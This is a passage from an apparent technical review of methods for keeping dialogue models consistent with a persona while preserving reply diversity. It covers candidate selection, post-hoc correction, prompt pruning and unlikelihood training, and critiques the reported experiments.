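Whether the extra variety helps depends on how the final answer is chosen. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) found that a more varied pool improved results on reasoning, mathematics and programming tasks with best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring reply, but not with majority voting, which keeps the most common answer. A good scorer can pick out the one correct solution in a pool of 20, whereas a vote would discard it.

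### Mutual information as a selection score

By Bayes' rule, the score that Li and colleagues used against dull replies in 2015, log p(reply | context) − λ log p(reply), ranks candidates in the same order as

(1 − λ) log p(reply | context) + λ log p(context | reply).

The second term measures how easily one could guess the context from the reply. Computing it requires a complete reply and another model trained to predict the earlier message from the later one. Li and colleagues therefore generated a list of candidates with the ordinary model first, then reordered the list by the full score.

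Suppose someone asks "How old are you?" and the ordinary model gives "I don't know" a log-probability of −2 and "Twenty-five" a log-probability of −4. Almost any question could have led to "I don't know", so the backward model gives this question a log-probability of −9 after that reply, compared with −3 after "Twenty-five". With λ = 0.5, "I don't know" scores −5.5 and "Twenty-five" scores −3.5, so the specific answer ranks higher.

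This reordering raised both BLEU and distinct-2 on Twitter conversations, so it is the main early counterexample to a fixed trade-off between the two scores. Each conversation received only one reply, so the gain in distinct-2 was at the corpus level. A later experiment on persona dialogue tested a mutual-information score and also measured consistency.

### Two thousand candidates for one reply

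Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *SimOAP*, took selection much further. Their method has three steps:

1. A dialogue model generates 2,000 candidates for each context, using top-k sampling with k = 100.
2. A word-matching formula called TF-IDF compares each candidate with the conversation so far. Shared words count for more if few of the candidates contain them. The 100 most similar candidates go on to the next step.
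3. An NLI classifier estimates how likely the persona is to entail each remaining candidate, and the system returns the one with the highest estimate.

They tested it on PERSONA-CHAT with two existing models, BERT-over-BERT (BoB) and Multi-GPT2, and compared it with two other selection scores. For the mutual-information score, they used the same 2,000 candidates and measured how well a backward model could predict the persona and conversation from each one. For the likelihood score, they took the most probable of 20 candidates after adjusting for length. The table's consistency score is an average in which each reply counts as 1 if the persona entails it, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it contradicts the persona. The last column gives the share of replies that duplicated another reply in the test without matching the human one.

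| Model | Selection | Consistency | Distinct-1 (%) | Distinct-2 (%) | Duplicates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoB | None | 0.114 | 5.62 | 17.77 | 8.63 |
| BoB | Likelihood | 0.048 | 5.20 | 17.21 | 23.10 |
| BoB | Mutual information | 0.353 | 5.27 | 20.22 | 3.55 |
| BoB | SimOAP | 0.579 | 4.21 | 18.78 | 0.65 |
| Multi-GPT2 | None | 0.145 | 3.92 | 29.57 | 1.65 |
| Multi-GPT2 | Likelihood | 0.124 | 1.88 | 11.24 | 34.80 |
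| Multi-GPT2 | Mutual information | 0.610 | 6.85 | 33.16 | 4.57 |
| Multi-GPT2 | SimOAP | 0.836 | 2.05 | 18.41 | 1.30 |

SimOAP produced the most consistent replies with both models. Its effect on diversity varied by model and measure. With BoB, distinct-1 fell, but distinct-2 rose slightly and duplicates almost disappeared. With Multi-GPT2, distinct-2 fell by more than a third. Choosing by likelihood was the worst option on almost every measure, making replies duller and slightly less consistent.

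Selecting Multi-GPT2's replies by mutual information quadrupled consistency and raised both distinct scores, so the 2015 finding also holds with a direct measure of consistency. The choice of selection score matters a lot. SimOAP chose from the same candidates, but its distinct-2 was little more than half as high. Some of the extra variety may have been odd wording, since the perplexity of the mutual-information replies, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, more than tripled. Human raters still found these replies more fluent than the unselected ones (3.04 versus 2.64 out of 5).

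SimOAP's consistency scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the classifier that picked the replies and the one that graded them were trained on the same NLI dataset. But human ratings also show a real improvement. Three graduate students rated 50 replies per method and counted a reply as consistent only if it was also relevant to the persona. SimOAP raised the average consistency rating from 0.22 to 0.70 for BoB and from 0.17 to 0.68 for Multi-GPT2.

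Zhou and colleagues also tried each filter separately. With BoB, selection by TF-IDF alone gave a distinct-2 of 23.00 and a consistency of only 0.070, while selection by NLI alone gave 18.44 and 0.818. This suggests that large-scale sampling made BoB's replies more varied and that selecting for persona support then removed most of the gain, as one would expect when a persona contains only a few facts. With Multi-GPT2, something other than the persona filter caused most of the fall in diversity, possibly longer replies. In a version that compared candidates with only the last two utterances, distinct-2 fell from 29.57 without selection to about 22 with either filter alone and 21 with both.

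SimOAP chose replies from two pools, one generated by the full BoB model and the other by a version about a third of its size. The smaller model's replies scored higher on both consistency (0.702) and distinct-2 (30.50), though raters found them less fluent.

The model's probabilities did not help identify the replies that SimOAP chose. When Zhou and colleagues ranked each pool of 2,000 candidates from most to least probable, the chosen replies had an average rank of 1,135, compared with about 1,000 for random picks. The pools contained good replies that greedy decoding or beam search would rarely have produced.

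More candidates weren't always better. In a test with 100 contexts, perplexity was lower with 2,000 candidates than with 200 or 1,000, but it rose again with 5,000 or more. Zhou and colleagues suspect that very large pools disrupt the filters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that, in general, a larger pool is more likely to contain a reply that scores well only because of a flaw in the scorer. An NLI filter, for example, might give its top score to a reply that copies a sentence from the persona and ignores the question.

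### From the pool to the user

All the diversity scores for SimOAP are corpus-level scores with one reply per context, so they don't measure how much the replies would differ if many users asked the same persona the same question. The size of the pool doesn't indicate this either. In the earlier example, the model answers the question about pets with "I don't know" 80% of the time and with each of ten specific replies 2% of the time. The table shows how often two separate runs of the system would give the same reply, assuming that the scorer prefers every specific reply to "I don't know".

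| Candidates | Scorer rates all ten specific replies equally | Scorer ranks the ten from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 64% | 64% |
| 16 | 10% | 16% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 100% |

A pool of 2,000 candidates would almost certainly contain all 11 replies. If the scorer breaks ties at random, users see ten of them. If it always ranks the same reply first, every user gets that reply, and per-context diversity is zero even though the pool is about as varied as it can be. Between those extremes, selection makes this model's replies far less repetitive. A scorer that only rejects contradictions gives results like those in the middle column, while one that picks the reply with the highest entailment score, as SimOAP does, gives results closer to those in the last column. Real candidates seldom match word for word, but the highest-scoring ones may well mean the same thing.

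*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an upper limit on how far best-of-n can move a model's replies from its usual ones. The divergence between the two distributions is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.8 for 16 candidates and 6.6 for 2,000. Selection never adds a reply that the model couldn't have given anyway, but with 2,000 candidates it can make a very rare reply the usual one.

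Measuring this effect properly takes a lot of computation. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, calculated per-context diversity from 16 outputs for each of 500 inputs, and corpus-level diversity from one output per input. Measuring per-context diversity this way for a best-of-16 system means running the whole selection 16 times, which takes 256 candidates per context, and for SimOAP it would take 32,000.

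When a language model selects the reply, its preferences might also narrow the results. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested this with short stories from two families of models at successive stages of training. Training made the models' own stories more predictable, but trained models did not prefer predictable stories any more than untrained models did when judging. The wording of the question mattered more. Trained judges failed a basic competence check when asked which story was more creative, but passed it when asked which was better. Developers who want varied replies may therefore do better to measure variety separately than to ask a judge which reply is more creative.

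### Choosing several replies together

A system can also show the user several replies, or need one reply for each of many contexts. Selection can then take the differences between the chosen replies into account. PoolDPP, a method from *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026), picks a set from a pool with a probability that grows with the quality of each reply and shrinks with the similarity between them. For two replies, the similarity factor is

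1 − s²,

where s is the similarity of their meanings on a scale up to 1. Two near-paraphrases with s = 0.95 get a factor of 0.10, and two different replies with s = 0.2 get 0.96, so the varied pair is about ten times as likely if the quality is equal.

One test used ambiguous database requests such as "Show me employees with managers in the NYC office", which could mean that either the employees or their managers work in New York. PoolDPP chose sets of three from pools of 200 candidates, and these sets covered more of the correct readings than sets from ordinary sampling, although sampling at a low temperature had the highest precision. The pools held at most 42% of the correct readings on average, and PoolDPP recovered a little over half of those, so most of the readings it missed were never in the pools.

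Selecting for variety also lowered accuracy in a test with school maths problems. When PoolDPP chose ten solutions almost entirely for their differences, 50% of the solutions were correct, compared with 68% for ordinary sampling. The share of problems with at least one correct solution fell only from 92.5% to 91.5%. The lower accuracy therefore matters more to a user who reads only the first solution than to one who can check all ten.

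Tsutsumi and Jinnai (2026), in *TalkMatrix*, applied joint selection to dialogue for games, where the lines have to suit their speakers and also differ from each other. Each of their 25 main scenarios has six characters, for example from Greek mythology, and six moments in a board or card game, such as victory or falling behind. The language model Qwen3.6-27B wrote 16 candidates for each of the 36 combinations. TalkMatrix then chooses one line for each combination using four terms:

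- **Character consistency:** how closely a character's lines resemble that character's profile.
- **Situation consistency:** how closely the lines match the description of the situation.
- **Character diversity:** how much different characters' lines differ in the same situation.
- **Situation diversity:** how much one character's lines differ between situations.

Each term is calculated for the character or situation that does worst on it. The overall score is the lowest of the four weighted terms, plus a bonus for lines that are typical of their 16 candidates. Suppose one selection scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on the four terms, and another scores 0.7 on all of them. TalkMatrix picks the second, although the first has a higher average. There are too many combinations to check them all, so the search starts from 30 random selections and improves them one line at a time.

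The language model GLM-4.7 scored each complete set of 36 lines from 0 to 10, with a professionally written set as the standard for a 5.

| Selection method | Judge's score | Difference from random |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.46 | |
| Each line for fit to its situation | 4.84 | −0.62 |
| Each line for fit to its character | 5.48 | +0.02 |
| Each line for being typical of its candidates | 6.04 | +0.58 |
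| All four terms, one situation at a time | 6.32 | +0.86 |
| TalkMatrix, all lines together | 6.44 | +0.98 |

Choosing each line only for its fit to the situation was worse than choosing at random. The lines that best match a description of victory probably sound alike whichever character speaks them. TalkMatrix lost its whole advantage when Tsutsumi and Jinnai removed character diversity from the score, which supports this explanation. Versions that used averages instead of the weakest values were no better than random choice either.

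Situation consistency did much better as the only term in a joint selection, scoring 0.74 above random. The apparent conflict with the table may arise because a score based on the weakest situation has little effect on the choices for the other five. The bonus for typical lines, which works well by itself, may have decided most of those choices.

The gain of 0.98 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.40 to 1.55, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Still, the judge's instructions listed almost the same four requirements that TalkMatrix optimises, which favours the method. All the lines were in Japanese, the scenarios involved only board or card games, and the scores came from a single judge model rather than from players. The wording became only slightly more varied, with distinct-1 rising from 0.625 to 0.637 and distinct-2 from 0.964 to 0.970.

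None of the four terms checks for contradictions. In one random selection for a game of Go, the warlord Liu Bei greets "Kongming" and "Zhuge" as two people, although both names belong to the same strategist. TalkMatrix happened to choose a different line, but Tsutsumi and Jinnai point out that TalkMatrix doesn't correct errors. A character whose profile mentions cats could claim to have two cats at the start of a match and three after losing, and both lines would count as consistent with the profile.

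## Experiments that correct a reply after it is generated

If a persona has two cats and a candidate reply says "I have three cats", a selection method can only choose another reply. A correction step can change "three" to "two", so it can help even when every candidate contains an error. However, the corrected replies may all repeat the same few facts. Researchers have seldom measured diversity before and after correction. The experiment that did so most directly found only a slight loss of diversity, but its test of consistency was weak.

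### Four stages of correction

A full correction step detects a conflict between a draft and its context, locates the words responsible, replaces them and rechecks the result. Suppose a model whose persona has two cats drafts four replies to a question about pets: "I have three cats", "No pets, sadly", "Yes, two cats" and "There's fur on everything I own". A detector that looks for contradictions flags the first two. A detector that requires the persona to support each reply also flags the fourth, so the system rewrites more drafts to match the persona.

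False alarms add to the rewriting. If 10% of drafts contradict the persona, and a detector flags 90% of those but also 10% of the rest, half of the drafts it flags contain no contradiction.

A method that locates the error precisely can keep the rest of the reply. For example, it can change only the wrong word in "I have three cats". Discarding the whole draft loses anything unusual in it but gives the model a chance to write something new.

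The effect on diversity probably depends most on where the replacement words come from. If they come from the persona, "No pets, sadly" may become another sentence about the persona's two cats, which lowers per-context diversity. But if the draft was "I don't know", adding a fact from each persona makes replies differ more across personas, which raises corpus-level diversity.

The recheck filters the new replies, so it can make them less diverse, as candidate selection can. It can also make a reply worse if the model's second judgement is worse than its first. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) had 11 models reconsider their answers to yes/no questions under five instructions. Average accuracy fell under all five, but least under a neutral instruction. More forceful instructions to switch answers added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

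### Masking words and rewriting

*Generate, Delete and Rewrite* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2020) presented an early design for persona dialogue. One network drafts a reply, and a second, trained on the labelled sentence pairs of Welleck and colleagues, decides whether the persona entails the draft. If it does not, the system masks the 10% of words in the draft with the highest attention weights, with a minimum of one word. A third network then writes the final reply from the persona and the masked draft.

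In one example, the speaker's mother is a dentist and the speaker is looking for a job. The other person wants to become a physical therapist. The first network drafts "I wish I could be a nurse". The second network labels this draft neutral, so the system masks "nurse". The final reply is "I want to be a dentist like my mom."

The persona doesn't rule out nursing, so the new reply is more consistent only in the strict sense. The same reason for masking would apply to "pilot" or "chef". If the system replaced those with "dentist" too, replies that could have given different ambitions would all give the same one.

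Five annotators judged 200 replies from each version of the system, counting irrelevant replies as inconsistent.

| Version | Consistent replies |
|---|---|
| First draft only | 40.1% |
| Rewriting without masking | 42.4% |
| Rewriting after masking random words | 40.0% |
| Full method | 49.2% |

Most of the gain therefore depended on masking the right words. The full method also had a distinct-2 of 0.227, compared with 0.158 for an ordinary Transformer and 0.209 for a model designed to give varied replies. The method appears to improve both consistency and diversity, but Song and colleagues gave no distinct-n scores for the first drafts, so the extra variety may have come from their new drafting network rather than from the correction. They did not report BLEU.

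### Changing as little as possible

A rewriter free to change the whole sentence may lose good material. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Persona-Grounded Dialogues via Grounded Minimal Edits*, trained an editor to keep everything unrelated to the persona. A classifier marks words that probably express personal facts, except those that already occur in the new persona or the conversation. A version of GPT-2 then fills the gaps left by removing the marked words. During training, the researchers also deleted whole sentences about the persona, which taught the model to add them where they were missing.

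One original reply is "do you think 40 is too old to go back to school?", but the persona is 72 years old. The automatic editor replaces "40 is" with "i am" and adds a second sentence, "i am seventy two years old." A human editor replaces "40" with "seventy two". Both edits keep the question about school. In this reply, the automatic edit lowers distinct-1 from 11/12 to 14/18, partly because it makes the reply longer. The human edit leaves it almost the same, at 12/13.

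The main test used 1,384 replies, chosen mostly because they contradicted the persona, with three human edits of each as references. The consistency score adds 50 points for every persona sentence that a reply entails and subtracts 50 for every one it contradicts.

| | BLEU | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 76.4 | −30.5 |
| DeLorean-FT, an adapted older method | 39.8 | +26.4 |
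| Minimal editor | 60.3 | +29.9 |

Here BLEU fell as consistency rose, the reverse of the pattern in which consistent replies gain BLEU. This happened because people changed only a few words, so an uncorrected reply already shares most of its words with the references, and BLEU mainly measures how little a system has changed. The human edits scored only 71.4 when compared with the other two edits of the same reply. That figure isn't strictly comparable, because it uses two references instead of three, but it suggests that even a perfect editor might score lower than no editing.

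Wu and colleagues reported no diversity score, but a second test gives some indirect evidence about diversity. They edited replies from the chatbot Blender in conversations that mix personal facts, general knowledge and empathy. According to judges, editing raised the share of replies that reflected the persona from 20.7% to 66.3%, while the share that showed empathy barely changed, from 29.3% to 29.0%. BLEU fell only from 3.23 to 3.10. A model trained directly on persona conversations reflected the persona in 82.7% of its replies but showed empathy in only 4.0%. Minimal editing therefore seems to preserve a range of conversational behaviour that direct persona training can lose.

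Correcting the replies did make the language worse, lowering the share of grammatical replies from 96.3% to 88.3%. In one failure from the main test, the correction changed a speaker who helped at a soup kitchen after growing up poor into one who would "help out at a lot of cash".

### Removing parts of the prompt

Another approach gives the model less context, which may make its replies more varied, and then corrects any conflicts with the omitted context. Chu, Chen and Nakayama (2024), in *Exploring and Controlling Diversity in LLM-Agent Conversation*, tested this on simulated residents of a small town who talk to each other. They took 20 conversations from an earlier simulation's logs and had LLaMA 3 8B run each one ten times from the same starting point.

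The prompt for each utterance contained task instructions, the current dialogue and four removable blocks: basic information about the speaker, memories, previous dialogues, and the environment. The researchers used Distinct-3 to measure variety in wording among the ten dialogues. They used the average similarity between dialogue embeddings as a rough measure of variety in meaning, with lower values indicating more variety.

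| Blocks removed | Similarity | Distinct-3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.791 | 0.535 |
| Basic information | 0.806 | 0.513 |
| Memories | 0.736 | 0.636 |
| Previous dialogues | 0.802 | 0.538 |
| Environment | 0.764 | 0.497 |
| All four | 0.511 | 0.800 |

When Chu and colleagues removed components of the prompt one at a time, only the removal of memories clearly increased variety. Removing basic information made the dialogues less varied on both measures, and removing the environment or previous dialogues gave conflicting results. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that every component of the prompt constrains diversity. Some of the smaller differences could be noise, since there were only 20 cases and the table gives no margins of error.

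In an appendix, the paper makes a weaker claim that fits the results much better, which is that the blocks constrain diversity collectively. Removing all four blocks together raised distinct-3 by 0.265, while the changes from removing each one separately add up to a gain of only 0.044. The blocks probably overlap in their effects, so when one is missing, the others still steer the conversation towards the same topics.

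Memories made up nearly two thirds of the prompt's words, excluding the instructions, so their large effect might be due to their length. But even one memory had a strong effect. When the prompt was stripped of everything removable, adding back only the memory that received the most attention cut distinct-3 from 0.800 to 0.595.

The length and order of the prompt also affect diversity. In a version without memories, lengthening the other blocks to 750 words by repeating items cut distinct-3 from 0.636 to 0.556, even though the repetition added no new facts. Reversing the order of the full prompt cut distinct-3 from 0.535 to 0.191, as the characters began to repeat themselves. Embedding similarity also fell, to 0.747, which would wrongly be read as more variety.

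### Choosing what to remove

Adaptive Prompt Pruning removes individual items from the prompt, such as single memories, instead of whole blocks. It scores each item using the model's attention weights, which control how much each earlier token contributes to the computation of the next one. It adds up the attention to all tokens in the item, averages over the reply's tokens and the model's attention heads, sums over the model's layers, and averages the result over three sample replies.

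A setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much to remove. The method goes through the items from highest to lowest score and removes each one unless that would push the total score of the removed items above λ times the combined score of all items. For example, if four items score 5, 3, 1 and 1 and λ is 0.6, the limit is 6. The method removes the first item, skips the second because the total would reach 8, and removes the third. It repeats this for every utterance and never removes the instructions or the current dialogue.

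Diversity generally rose with λ for LLaMA 3, but most of the gain came when λ was close to its maximum of 1. Distinct-3 was 0.594 at λ = 0.85 and 0.800 at λ = 1. One reason is that attention moves to whatever remains, so at λ = 0.6 total attention to the removable items fell by only 19%.

In the researchers' example, a pub owner talks to an app developer. With the full prompt, both sample conversations start with the app and later turn to the same mayoral candidate. At λ = 0.85, one starts with a drinks order and moves to a new art gallery, while the other is about cocktail classes and local politics.

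The effect was much smaller in other models.

| Model | Similarity, λ = 0 | Similarity, λ = 1 | Distinct-3, λ = 0 | Distinct-3, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 | 0.791 | 0.511 | 0.535 | 0.800 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.762 | 0.597 | 0.668 | 0.714 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.712 | 0.629 | 0.778 | 0.790 |
| Mistral | 0.691 | 0.668 | 0.724 | 0.745 |

All four models gave more varied dialogues when everything removable was taken out of the prompt, but intermediate settings were less reliable. Qwen's distinct-3 fell to 0.599 at λ = 0.9. Repetition accounts for only part of the drop. The share of Qwen's dialogues ending with a repeated utterance rose from 11% to 39%, but it was still 33% at λ = 1, where distinct-3 was highest. Chu and colleagues suggest that the few memories left in the prompt at high settings may also have constrained Qwen more strongly than LLaMA 3. Anyone using λ to control diversity would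 therefore have to test it on each model.

### Regenerating replies that conflict

A character may contradict a memory that has been removed from its prompt. Chu and colleagues therefore show each new utterance and the removed items to the same LLaMA 3 model and ask it to rate their inconsistency from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most inconsistent. The system averages three such scores. If the average exceeds 6.67, the system discards the utterance and tries another one generated from the same shortened prompt, up to three times. If none passes, it keeps the utterance with the lowest score.

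Without correction, inconsistency was lowest with the full prompt and highest with all removable items gone, but it didn't rise steadily in between. The second-highest score came at λ = 0.15. With correction, inconsistency scores fell below the uncorrected full-prompt level, while diversity dropped slightly in some ranges of λ. This seems to be a good result, since the corrected replies were more varied than those from the full prompt and more consistent with it.

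The main difficulty is that the same checker produced both the scores used to choose the replies and the scores used to judge them. Choosing the lowest of several noisy scores lowers the average even if the replies don't improve. Suppose every reply is equally inconsistent and the checker gives it 6, 7 or 8 at random. Without correction, the average score is 7. With up to three new attempts, the system finds a 6 about 80% of the time, and the average score of the chosen replies falls to 6.2. Scoring the chosen replies again would remove this effect, but the paper doesn't mention doing so.

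The comparison with the full prompt is also uneven. The full-prompt replies were first attempts, while the corrected ones had up to four chances to get a low score. A fair test would let the system regenerate full-prompt replies by the same rule.

The researchers did not validate the checker's scores separately, relying instead on earlier evidence that language models' judgements agree well with people's. LLaMA 3's average scores give reason to doubt the checker's accuracy. They ranged from 7.02 with the full prompt to 7.88 with everything removed, so even the most consistent condition averaged above the threshold for a conflict. Either most full-prompt replies conflicted with the prompt, or the checker's scores were too high.

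A second checker, GPT-4o-mini, gave averages from 3.00 to 6.68. As with LLaMA 3, inconsistency was lowest with the full prompt and highest with the shortest one, which gives some support to the overall trend. But GPT-4o-mini's averages spanned 3.7 points, compared with 0.9 for LLaMA 3, so LLaMA 3 may distinguish poorly between consistent and inconsistent replies. A threshold of 6.67 would also flag far fewer replies with GPT-4o-mini.

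A poor checker also affects the diversity result. If it rejected replies almost at random, the system would draw replacements from the same distribution, and diversity would hardly change. The small loss would then be weak evidence of how much diversity would fall if the checker removed real contradictions. An accurate checker might reject many of the most unusual replies because they ignored the missing memories.

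Chu and colleagues acknowledge another limit of regeneration. If someone asks a character "What is your major?" and the answer is among the removed items, the model can only guess again with each attempt. Showing the model the relevant item and asking it to revise the reply would help more, but would also restore some of the material that had made the conversations alike.

### Temperature, top-p and ten candidates

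Pruning is worthwhile only if it works better than simpler ways to get variety. Chu and colleagues compared it with raising the temperature above the default of 0.8, raising top-p above the default of 0.9, and prompting for ten candidate utterances, from which the system picked one at random. GPT-4 rated coherence from 1 to 5.

| Method | Similarity | Distinct-3 | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt, default settings | 0.791 | 0.535 | 4.1 |
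| Temperature 1.0 | 0.791 | 0.578 | 4.2 |
| Top-p 0.99 | 0.800 | 0.569 | 4.3 |
| Ten candidates | 0.634 | 0.695 | 3.5 |
| Pruning, λ = 0.85 | 0.771 | 0.594 | 4.5 |
| Pruning and temperature 1.0 | 0.778 | 0.634 | 4.6 |
| Pruning and top-p 0.99 | 0.776 | 0.624 | 4.5 |
| Pruning and ten candidates | 0.645 | 0.740 | 4.0 |

The higher temperature and top-p settings changed the wording but did not lower similarity, which fits Tevet and Berant's finding that decoding mostly affects form. Pruning did slightly better on both measures of diversity and gave more coherent dialogues. But its distinct-3 score was only 0.016 higher than the score at temperature 1.0, and the researchers tried just one higher temperature. A comparison across many settings, like that of Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, might have found a temperature that matched pruning in variety of wording.

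Asking for ten candidates increased diversity far more than pruning at λ = 0.85. The utterances it produced were about half as long, which inflates distinct-3, but the drop in similarity suggests that topics also varied more. The dialogue became less coherent, however. In one sample, a character answers a question about mixology by bringing up the mayoral election, and the conversation then alternates between the two topics.

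Combining pruning with the other methods raised distinct-3 every time. With ten candidates, however, similarity also rose slightly, so the extra variety was in wording rather than meaning. Because the comparison includes no inconsistency scores, it can't show whether pruning gives more variety than a higher temperature at the same level of consistency, which is what a developer would most need to know.

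### Diversity before and after self-revision

More recent systems use a language model to revise a draft, often its own. *Enhancing Goal-oriented Proactive Dialogue Systems via Consistency Reflection and Correction* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) applied this to chatbots that steer a conversation towards recommending something, such as a film. One model writes a reply, identifies any conflict with the context and suggests a correction. A second model uses these notes to write the final reply. In one case, the draft gave a film's director as its leading actor, and the correction listed the actual cast.

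The table gives results on Chinese conversations. Distinct-2 is a corpus-level score here.

| Model | BLEU-2, without | BLEU-2, with correction | Distinct-2, without | Distinct-2, with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.255 | 0.280 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| T5 | 0.250 | 0.278 | 0.080 | 0.077 |
| GPT-2 | 0.301 | 0.344 | 0.075 | 0.074 |
| DialoGPT | 0.262 | 0.323 | 0.041 | 0.062 |
| Phi-3 | 0.253 | 0.275 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
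| Mistral | 0.275 | 0.311 | 0.060 | 0.061 |
| LLaMA 3 | 0.276 | 0.318 | 0.095 | 0.095 |

BLEU-2 rose for every model, while distinct-2 stayed about the same for most. Distinct-2 fell clearly only for BART. It rose by half for DialoGPT, which started with the least varied replies. On a similar set of English conversations, a score for the correct use of supplied facts rose by 13 to 22 points, and distinct-2 never changed by more than 0.003. These results show little sign of a general trade-off.

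These experiments don't isolate the effect of revision, though. The corrected systems had extra training, partly on notes written by GPT-4o, which may have caused some of the improvement. In a further test, the model that writes the correction seemed to affect diversity more than the one that finds the error. With DialoGPT finding errors, distinct-2 was 0.062 when DialoGPT also corrected them and 0.089 when LLaMA 3 did. With DialoGPT writing the corrections, changing the error-finding model gave a range of only 0.062 to 0.072. Zhang and colleagues still list the balance between consistency and diversity as an unsolved problem, because aiming for more variety could introduce new errors.

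*Post Persona Alignment for Multi-Session Dialogue Generation* (Chen, Nishida and colleagues, 2025) describes a design closer to that of Chu and colleagues. GPT-3.5 drafts a reply from the current conversation alone. The system then looks for persona facts and memories that resemble the draft, and the model revises the draft to include them. A draft about weekend plans might lead the system to a memory about hiking, even if the other person's question had nothing to do with hiking.

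Searching for memories with a draft reply and then revising the draft raised the consistency score from 0.221 to 0.456, compared with giving the model everything at once. The entropy of word sequences rose from 5.18 to 5.75, while word overlap with the reference replies fell from 0.241 to 0.182. A version that searched with the conversation instead of the draft scored 0.363 for consistency and 5.57 for entropy, so searching with the draft accounted for part of the gain. Chen and colleagues did not score the drafts, so revision may have either increased or reduced their diversity.

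The studies therefore differ on whether correction raises or lowers diversity. Zhang and colleagues found it mostly unchanged, Chen and colleagues found it higher, and *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026) reports a slight fall in distinct-2 after several rounds of persona refinement. The results differ partly because the comparisons use different starting points and scores. Only Chu and colleagues compared several conversations from the same starting point with and without correction.

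*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) defines a more direct measure for reasoning problems, the share of questions that still have at least two different answers after several attempts have each been revised. A version for dialogue would have to count different meanings instead, and check that the revised replies were consistent. Otherwise a system could score well by leaving its contradictions uncorrected.

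Repeated revision might make texts more alike, because the model applies the same preferences each time. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 revised 50 machine-learning abstracts ten times each. At temperature 0, every abstract stopped changing, after 2.6 revisions on average. Similarly, *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated paraphrasing tends to settle into a stable cycle of versions.

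Revision reduces diversity only if the final versions are more alike than the drafts were. Ten drafts can settle into ten different final versions that are as varied as before. *LLM Review* (2026) tries to keep stories from becoming alike by letting several agents comment on each other's first drafts but not see the revised ones.

Language models can make human-written texts more alike by editing them. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) had language models edit 86 essays that people wrote in 2021, based on expert feedback. The edits made the essays less diverse and moved them in the same direction whichever model made them. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) studied the reverse, with people editing a language model's drafts. Their edits made the drafts less alike in style, but the edited drafts were still more alike than texts the participants had written without help.

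## Comparisons of models trained to keep a persona

Decoding, selection and correction all start from a model's probabilities, which training changes. A model trained on persona conversations may give "I have no pets" almost no chance of appearing, but it may also give one safe reply so much probability that later steps have little variety to work with. Verine and colleagues designed losses for recall to widen a model's range, while most persona training methods are designed only for consistency. The effect of persona training on variety is harder to establish than the effect of a decoding setting, because two trained models usually differ in several ways at once.

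### Training against contradictions

Ordinary training raises the probability of each word in human replies, but never shows the model a reply it should avoid. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, added examples of bad replies. Their loss is

−Σ log p(word of a good reply) − α Σ β log(1 − p(unwanted word)),

where α sets the weight of the second part and β can give some unwanted words more weight than others. With both set to 1, an unwanted word adds 2.30 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, but only 0.01 if its probability is 0.01. Training therefore concentrates on the unwanted words that the model is most likely to use.

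The examples came from the labelled sentence pairs of Welleck and colleagues. Entailed and neutral replies served as good examples, and every word of a contradictory reply counted as unwanted. The next table shows the model's perplexity on replies to a single earlier sentence. A lower value means the model assigns the reply a higher probability.

| Relation to the earlier sentence | Ordinary training | With unlikelihood training |
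|---|---|---|
| Entailed, from the same conversation | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Entailed, matched by label only | 17.5 | 26.6 |
| Neutral | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| Contradictory | 12.5 | 248.9 |

Before unlikelihood training, the model gave contradictions a higher probability than neutral replies, probably because contradictions share so many words with the sentence they contradict. For example, after a speaker said they didn't like running, "I love running" had a perplexity of 25.5 and "I despise running" 29.9. Unlikelihood training raised the first to 226.9 and lowered the second to 9.4. In tests with whole conversations, the model gave a neutral reply a higher probability than a contradictory one 70% of the time, up from 37%.

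The researchers supplied the sentences for these tests, so the results don't show how often the model's own replies contradict a persona. (Sato and colleagues later found that unlikelihood training improved lists of generated candidates.) The comparison also seems to combine two changes, because the new model learned from the good sentence pairs as well as the contradictions.

The evidence is mixed on whether training against contradictions also makes some good replies less likely. Perplexity rose by half for the replies in the table's second row, which are consistent but less natural. This may be because the loss penalises every word in a contradiction. If "I have three cats" is a contradiction, the loss penalises "three" but also "I", "have" and "cats", which a correct reply about two cats needs. But in the tests with whole conversations, consistent replies became slightly more likely.

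Li and colleagues measured word use in models trained with a different loss, which penalises words that the model uses more often than people do. The most common words, which make up 40% of human usage, made up 49% of the ordinary model's. With the loss weighted at α = 100, their share fell to 43%, while word overlap with human replies fell only from 0.199 to 0.190. Top-p sampling at p = 0.5 lowered the share about as much, but reduced the overlap to 0.160. People comparing conversations also preferred the models trained with this loss to the ordinary one.

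Training can also reduce copying, an easy way to stay faithful to a source. On conversations based on Wikipedia passages, the ordinary model copied 44% of its word sequences from the context, compared with 16% for people. Training with a third loss cut the model's figure to 23% but slightly reduced its overlap with the human replies. The researchers tested the contradiction loss and the word-use loss on separate models, so their results don't show how the contradiction loss affects diversity.

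### QuirkyMind and "spurious" diversity

*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* measures consistency and diversity. It presents QuirkyMind, a method for personas with unexpected opinions, such as a climate activist who supports nuclear energy. The personas come from the American Trends Panel, a US opinion survey.

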